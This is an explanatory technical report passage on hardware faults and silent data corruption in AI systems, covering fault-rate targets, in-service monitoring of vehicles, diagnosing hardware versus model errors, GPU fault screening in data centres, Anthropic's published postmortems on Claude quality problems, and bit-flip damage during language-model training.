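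Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". It mentions redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to do this, but gives no failure rate or test method. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 15 does not apply directly to type-approved cars or civil aircraft, but the European Commission has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules for them under the vehicle and aviation laws.

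The older safety standards set numerical limits, while the newer documents on AI mostly describe what the safety argument should cover.

### Whether the targets misdirect effort

A developer of neural networks could object that 10 FIT is an absurd target for the hardware when the network makes far more mistakes. If an intact network dangerously misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours, its failure rate is 100,000 FIT. Reducing memory faults from 10 to 5 FIT would then lower the total by 0.005 per cent, and the same money might buy better training data. Clause 9.4.4 of TR 5469 partly supports this objection, since it describes the vulnerability of deep neural networks to soft errors as low.

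Fowler makes a related criticism of safety practice in rail and air traffic management. He argues that analysing how a safety function fails cannot show that the overall risk is tolerable. Engineers first have to work out how much risk remains when the function works as designed. A braking system with no hardware faults is still dangerous if it often brakes too late.

But a count of events is a poor measure of harm if another check can catch the network's errors. For example, a radar check might catch 99.9 per cent of the network's dangerous misses. All the numbers in this table are invented except the 1,000 FIT.

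| Cause | Events per billion hours | Events that get past the radar check |
|---|---|---|
| The intact network misses a pedestrian | 100,000 | 100 |
| A flipped weight causes one miss | 1,000 | 1 |
| Or: a flipped weight causes 40 misses | 1,000 | About 40 |
| A power supply shared by the network, radar and brakes fails | 50 | 50 |

A flipped weight can cause many misses because it stays in use, for four hours on average if it flips at a random moment in an eight-hour shift. If the vehicle has to brake for ten pedestrians an hour and the damaged network misses them all, the radar check has to work 40 times in a row. In that worst case, flipped weights cause about a fifth of the harm. If each harmful flip caused only one miss, protecting the weight memory would prevent less than 1 per cent of the harm, and the objection would be right about that memory. An intact network's mistakes are usually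 more scattered, and they also show up in accuracy tests, where developers can find and reduce them.

The shared power supply fails 2,000 times less often than the network makes an error, but its failures cause half as much harm as the network's errors because they disable both the network and the safeguard. Better training data would not reduce the harm from these power failures.

The objection is therefore a good reason to redirect effort. The strictest targets should apply to the radar check, the brakes and whatever they share with the network. If the radar check is independent, a flipped weight endangers someone only when that check fails too, so such faults use up much less of the 10 FIT. The weight memory should still have inexpensive protection, such as error correction or a checksum every second. Spending heavily to cut its failure rate from 5 FIT to 1 makes sense only in a vehicle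 that has no backup for the network.

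## Watching devices in service and diagnosing failures

A safety case depends on assumed fault rates, such as 500 FIT per megabit for the delivery vehicle's memory. Once the vehicles are in service, their maker can check these rates, withdraw devices that are wearing out and investigate wrong decisions, but only if the vehicles record the necessary data.

### What to record

| Record | Trend to look for | Response |
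|---|---|---|
| Corrected memory errors, with addresses | Repeated errors at one address | Stop using that part of the memory, or replace the board |
| Chip temperature | Hotter than before under the same load | Clean or replace the fan |
| Supply voltage | Deeper dips when the motor starts | Check the battery and connectors |
| Resets, with the cause | More than in similar vehicles | Withdraw the vehicle until someone finds the cause |
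| Missed deadlines | A rise without a software change | Check the cooling, then the processor |
| Rejected sensor readings | One camera rejected more often than others | Clean, recalibrate or replace it |
| Model and driver versions | More faults in every vehicle with one update | Return to the previous version |

Most of these trends are hard to interpret without comparing them across devices. If missed deadlines rise in only one vehicle, its hardware is the likely cause. An update or a heatwave is the likely cause if they rise in every vehicle on the same day.

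The threshold for withdrawal should follow from the expected rate. Suppose the vehicle has error-correcting memory and logs each corrected flip. At one flip in 10,000 hours, a vehicle running around the clock should average m = 168/10,000 = 0.0168 flips a week. When m is this small, the chance of at least k flips is roughly

mᵏ/k!

This gives 0.00014 for two flips and 0.0000008 for three. In a fleet of 10,000, withdrawing every vehicle with two corrected flips in a week would remove one or two healthy vehicles a week, while requiring three would remove one about every two and a half years. The software should count neighbouring flips from a single particle as one event.

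Investigators will also need the exact images the network received. Ten seconds of uncompressed video takes about 1.8 gigabytes. If the vehicle constantly wrote this video to its 64-gigabyte flash chip, it would wear the chip out in about 12 days. The vehicle should therefore keep the last ten seconds in working memory and save them to flash only after a failed check, hard braking or a collision.

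### Self-tests and known-answer tests

At start-up, software can test parts that are hard to test on the road. It can write patterns to memory and read them back, compare the stored weights with their factory checksum, and let the watchdog expire to see whether the brakes respond. It can also feed the error-correction circuit a deliberately corrupted word. Because some defects appear only when a chip is hot, the software should repeat arithmetic tests after the vehicle has been running for a while.

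A known-answer test runs the network on a stored image whose correct result the maker has already calculated. The software should compare a checksum of every layer's output, since the final class often stays the same despite an error. With 8-bit arithmetic, the values must match exactly. Several images are better than one, because multiplying by an input of zero can hide a fault. Each run takes 25 milliseconds, so the vehicle has to skip about one camera image.

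This test detects a circuit that is wrong every time, but not one that is rarely wrong. Google's defective processors produced a median of one wrong output in about 1,220 hours of checking. At that rate, running the test once a minute for a year would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of detecting an error. The test also bypasses the camera, so it doesn't detect a cracked lens.

### Predicting wear

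ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023), the draft report on predictive maintenance, defines a degrading fault as one that worsens over time and can cause an error only after it passes a critical threshold. The maker has to detect the fault and respond before then. Remaining useful life is the estimated time until a part stops working within its specifications.

Flash memory wear is fairly easy to monitor because the vehicle can count how much data it writes. If the chip can survive 192 terabytes of writing and the vehicle has written 150, the remaining 42 will last 4,200 hours at 10 gigabytes an hour, or nearly six months of continuous use. ISO does not call such expected wear a fault, but a chip that wore out twice as fast as the same chip in other vehicles would probably have a fault.

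Prediction can't help with particle strikes, because the transient faults they cause don't start as degrading faults. It may not give much warning of processors that calculate wrongly either, since the standard readings on ByteDance's defective GPUs looked normal. Zheng and colleagues also found that a GPU's error rate typically rose once it started making errors. The first confirmed error may therefore be the only warning, and is a good reason to withdraw the device.

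### Telling a hardware fault from a model mistake

Suppose the delivery vehicle brakes late for a pedestrian and its log shows a low score for "pedestrian". Investigators can look for the cause in six steps.

1. Before switching off the power, save the raw images, the log and a copy of the working memory, including the weights. Record the software versions, temperature, voltage and clock speed.
2. Replay the images many times on the same device with the saved weights, at the original temperature and load.
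3. Replay them on a reference device, a healthy unit of the same type with the same software. Use the saved weights first and then the factory weights.
4. Compare the output of each layer and find the first one that differs.
5. Swap the camera, cable and computer board between the devices, one at a time.
6. Repeat the replay with an earlier software version and with similar images.

The investigators then check whether the error follows the device, the software version or the input.

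| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both devices with the factory weights, and on similar images | Model mistake | Add such scenes to the training data |
| Wrong on both devices, but only with one software version | Software fault | Return to the previous version |
| Wrong on both devices, but only with the saved weights | Flipped weight | Look for earlier errors at that memory address |
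| Always wrong on the original device, right on the reference | Permanent processor fault | Replace the board |
| Sometimes wrong on the original device, right on the reference | Intermittent fault | Withdraw the device, then test it hot and under load |
| New images are damaged wherever one camera is fitted | Sensor fault | Replace or recalibrate the camera |
| Right in every replay | Transient fault, timing fault or incomplete record | Check the timestamps, then treat the device as suspect |

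A hardware fault and a weakness in the model can combine to cause a failure. A scratched lens may produce an image that an intact network handles badly, so the same image will cause the error on an undamaged device too, even though the original fault is in the hardware. Investigators should inspect the image before attributing the error to the model.

Comparing intermediate values can identify the faulty circuit. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance GPU that produced wrong values at regular intervals in a matrix. The researchers traced them to one of the chip's execution units, which made errors only when its matrix circuits did the multiplication. The unit's other arithmetic circuits gave correct results for the same inputs.

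A replay is useful only if healthy devices produce identical bits. Integer arithmetic makes this easy, but floating-point software has to add numbers in a fixed order. Zheng and colleagues report that doing so changed the time per training step by less than 0.01 per cent and cut debugging time by 70 per cent.

Close monitoring can also hide a fault, as with a heisenbug. On two defective GPUs, errors became less frequent when researchers added detailed monitoring. Checking results after every operation also increased running time by 684 per cent, while checking only where GPUs exchange data increased it by 4.3 per cent. Investigators should therefore start with coarse checks and add detail once they know roughly where the error is.

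### When the error does not come back

If a matrix checksum in the vehicle flags a wrong result but 1,000 replays are all correct, engineers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the error occurs in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 replays. Some of ByteDance's GPUs repeated their error as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Ruling out a fault that rare would take 300 million correct replays, or 87 days at 25 milliseconds each.

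The investigators can still estimate whether the device is defective. Assume that one device in 1,000 is defective and makes an error every 1,220 hours, while a healthy one has a transient calculation error every million hours. The last figure is invented for illustration. The odds that the error came from a defective device are then

(0.001/1,220) ÷ (0.999/1,000,000) ≈ 0.82

or a probability of about 45 per cent. A second error within the next 1,000 hours would raise it to 99.8 per cent. If those 1,000 hours passed without an error, the probability would still be 27 per cent.

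A faulty device can also pass its tests. The Qantas unit passed its tests after a fault in 2006 and failed again two years later. Lei and colleagues describe a GPU with a memory fault that passed every offline test after a restart, but the fault returned a month later. Another GPU triggered six warnings in a month, but no diagnostic tool could reproduce the problem. All the confirmed hardware errors in their study came from lasting faults in particular devices, though the errors appeared irregularly.

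If the computer controls brakes, replacing it after the first unexplained error is probably right. For less critical equipment, the operator could wait for a second error, as long as the record of the first stays with the part's serial number when the part moves to another device.

### Screening processors in data centres

Operators of large AI services have thousands of identical machines to compare, but they can't rely on tests done before installation. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs in training, notes that heavy AI workloads can activate defects that factory stress tests would probably miss. Meta therefore keeps testing machines in service. According to ZenML, which summarises how companies operate language models, one of Meta's three detection mechanisms, Fleetscanner, looks for performance outliers.

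Lei and colleagues ran the chip vendor's diagnostics on eight machines that had already produced silent errors. The tests took hours and found only two of the eight. An earlier ByteDance study had reported a detection rate of about 70 per cent. Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to screening before service, which had removed the machines that such tests detect easily.

Engineers can instead test devices with the real work. Lockwood, in *Silent data corruption*, recommends rerunning the calculation from a checkpoint (a saved state of the training run) to see whether the odd behaviour returns. At ByteDance, engineers restarted one run ten times from the same checkpoint. At least six restarts showed sudden jumps in error, but at different steps. A software bug would normally appear at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and found a defective GPU.

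*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that searches for one bad GPU among thousands. It groups the machines by the rows and columns of a grid and replays the work in each group. If 10,000 machines form a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns, the faulty machine is where the failing row and the failing column meet.

Zheng and colleagues instead give two halves of the cluster the same data and compare checksums at the boundaries between stages of the model. This adds 3 per cent to the running time. When the checksums differ, operators remove the suspect group and resume training within an hour, while a more detailed offline replay finds the faulty GPU. The system had handled 40 incidents when they published the paper.

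AEGIS, a system by Lei and colleagues, checks calculations during training. It uses matrix checksums and compares values that training software already calculates twice to save memory. When two results disagree or a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS verifies the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be idle.

In 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs and slowed training by 0.86 per cent. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure. Thirteen occurred in the first half of the period and five in the second. This drop is consistent with the removal of faulty GPUs, but with so few incidents it could also be due to chance. Other tests found one faulty GPU that AEGIS had missed. One AEGIS alarm came from a software bug that made a program write outside its permitted memory.

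Ordinary health checks test mainly for wrong results, so they can miss machines that are only slow. *GUARD* describes a system that looks for these machines by monitoring performance during training and testing suspect machines offline.

### Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025

Chatbot users can see the effects of a fault without being able to tell where it is. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why Claude models gave worse answers in August and early September 2025. The three faults were as hard to diagnose as a broken chip, although none of them was one.

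| What broke | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Routing software sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts | From 5 August, with the fix complete by 18 September | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips, had a wrong setting | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
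| New code triggered a bug in the compiler, which translates programs into chip instructions | Late August to 12 September | The most likely next word sometimes dropped out |

The routing fault grew when a routine change on 29 August altered how the system shared work between servers. It affected some users repeatedly because their follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one misrouted message.

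The compiler bug's history goes back to at least December 2024. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word and then chooses among the likely ones. On TPUs, some of these calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so different parts of the program could identify different words as most likely, and the most likely word could then disappear from the list. Engineers added a workaround that month.

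In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. This bug caused a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely words to sometimes return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together.

A short test program failed on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors, which tied the bug to the platform and its compiler rather than to one damaged chip. The symptoms closely resembled those of an intermittent hardware fault. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but they removed the code there too as a precaution.

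Anthropic blames the slow detection partly on noisy evaluations and on Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. If a model answers 80 per cent of 1,000 test questions correctly, for example, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. A fault that ruined the answers to 0.8 per cent of requests would lower the score by only 0.64 points, well within that margin. Reducing the margin to that size would take about 15,000 questions, and even then a test that bypassed the faulty routing would miss the fault.

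Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so the engineers often lacked the input needed for a replay. The symptoms differed between platforms, and nobody immediately connected the rise in complaints on 29 August with the routine change that day.

Anthropic corrected the routing, added a test for unexpected characters, and replaced the approximate method with a slightly slower exact one. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

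### A comparable account from 2026

In April 2026, after another series of complaints, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again described three overlapping causes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. From 26 March, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April, a new instruction to keep answers short reduced the quality of the code. The company had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

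These faults were in the product built around the model, and Anthropic says the system that runs the model was unaffected. Its tests again failed to reproduce the problems at first. The deletion bug appeared only in old sessions, and two unrelated internal changes made it hard to reproduce. Broader evaluations later showed that the instruction about length caused a 3 per cent drop. Anthropic said more staff would use the same version as the public, and that it would test every change to such instructions more widely and release risky changes gradually.

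The operator is detailed and admits mistakes in both accounts, but outsiders cannot replay the requests to check its version. Fortune (2026) reports that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and accused the company of dismissing their complaints. One user welcomed the explanation but did not trust that the company had found every fault.

### Faults during training

A hardware error during training can become part of the model. In each training step, the network processes some text in a forward pass. A backward pass then calculates gradients, which determine how each weight should change. If a hardware error produces a wrong gradient, the weights change incorrectly, and the next step starts from those weights.

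Such errors are a regular problem in large training runs. *LLM-PRISM* cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two. AEGIS found 18 incidents, a rate of about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs, which is close to Meta's rate of about one every 200 hours.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* measures the damage in LLaMA-type language models. The researchers flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications about once every 100 training steps, for one to five steps at a time. Only flips in exponent bits measurably affected the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. Faults in the backward pass did far more harm than faults in the forward pass. The table shows the loss after 10,000 steps.

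| Weights in the model | No faults | Faults | Faults with detection and recalculation | Extra time per step for detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.0% |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 0.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 | 0.6% |

A rise in loss from 3.50 to 3.61 means the model gives the correct next word about 10 per cent less probability on average. Each fault set training back by roughly 30 to 40 steps. These faults were much more frequent than in real training. In a shorter test with one fault every 1,000 steps, the average loss was no higher than without faults.

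The detection method measures how much the weights change in each step. If the update suddenly jumps in size, the software repeats the step. The alarm becomes more sensitive if the gradients jump at the same time. The researchers switched the fault off during each repeat, so the recalculation always ran on working hardware. On a defective GPU, the repeated step could go wrong again, although the irregular errors at ByteDance suggest that it usually would not.

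Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *TrainSDC* that watching for sudden jumps in the loss can miss damaging faults. They flipped bits in the outputs of different parts of a language model. Faults in the queries and keys, which the model uses to decide which earlier words matter, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest lasting damage of any forward-pass faults. Faults in most other parts caused a bigger immediate jump that later faded.

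TrainSDC therefore calculates the queries and keys twice and compares the results. For the rest of the forward pass, it compares the size of the values across GPUs and repeats the step if one stands out.

In the backward pass, it multiplies all gradients by 2¹⁵, then divides them by the same number before updating the weights. Most gradients, like most weights, are so small that flipping the top exponent bit makes them enormous, turning 2⁻¹² into 2¹¹⁶, for example. After scaling, the same gradient is 2³, and the flip reduces it almost to zero, which does much less harm than making it enormous.

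When each fault damaged 100,000 values, unprotected training broke down completely, while training with TrainSDC ended with a loss only about 0.0006 higher than without faults. TrainSDC added 1.65 per cent to the training time of Llama 3.2-1B and 6.76 per cent to that of Qwen3-0.6B. These tests used only transient faults. A permanent defect might corrupt both calculations of the queries and keys in the same way, and comparing them would then not reveal it.

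Xia and colleagues also tested the method that monitors the size of updates and measured an overhead of 11 to 12 per cent, compared with at most 1 per cent in the original paper. Different software or hardware may explain the difference, so a developer should measure the overhead on its own system. The damage from silent data corruption is also hard to predict. *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*, which used real defective hardware, reports that it depends strongly on how stable the training is.

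If a damaged model reaches the delivery vehicle, the usual checks will not detect the damage. The factory checksum matches because the maker calculated it from the damaged weights. A replay gives the same wrong answer on every device, so the procedure above would classify the error as a model mistake. To find the cause, the developer would have to restart training from an earlier checkpoint on healthy hardware, with the same data and a fixed order of calculation, and compare the resulting weights bit by bit.
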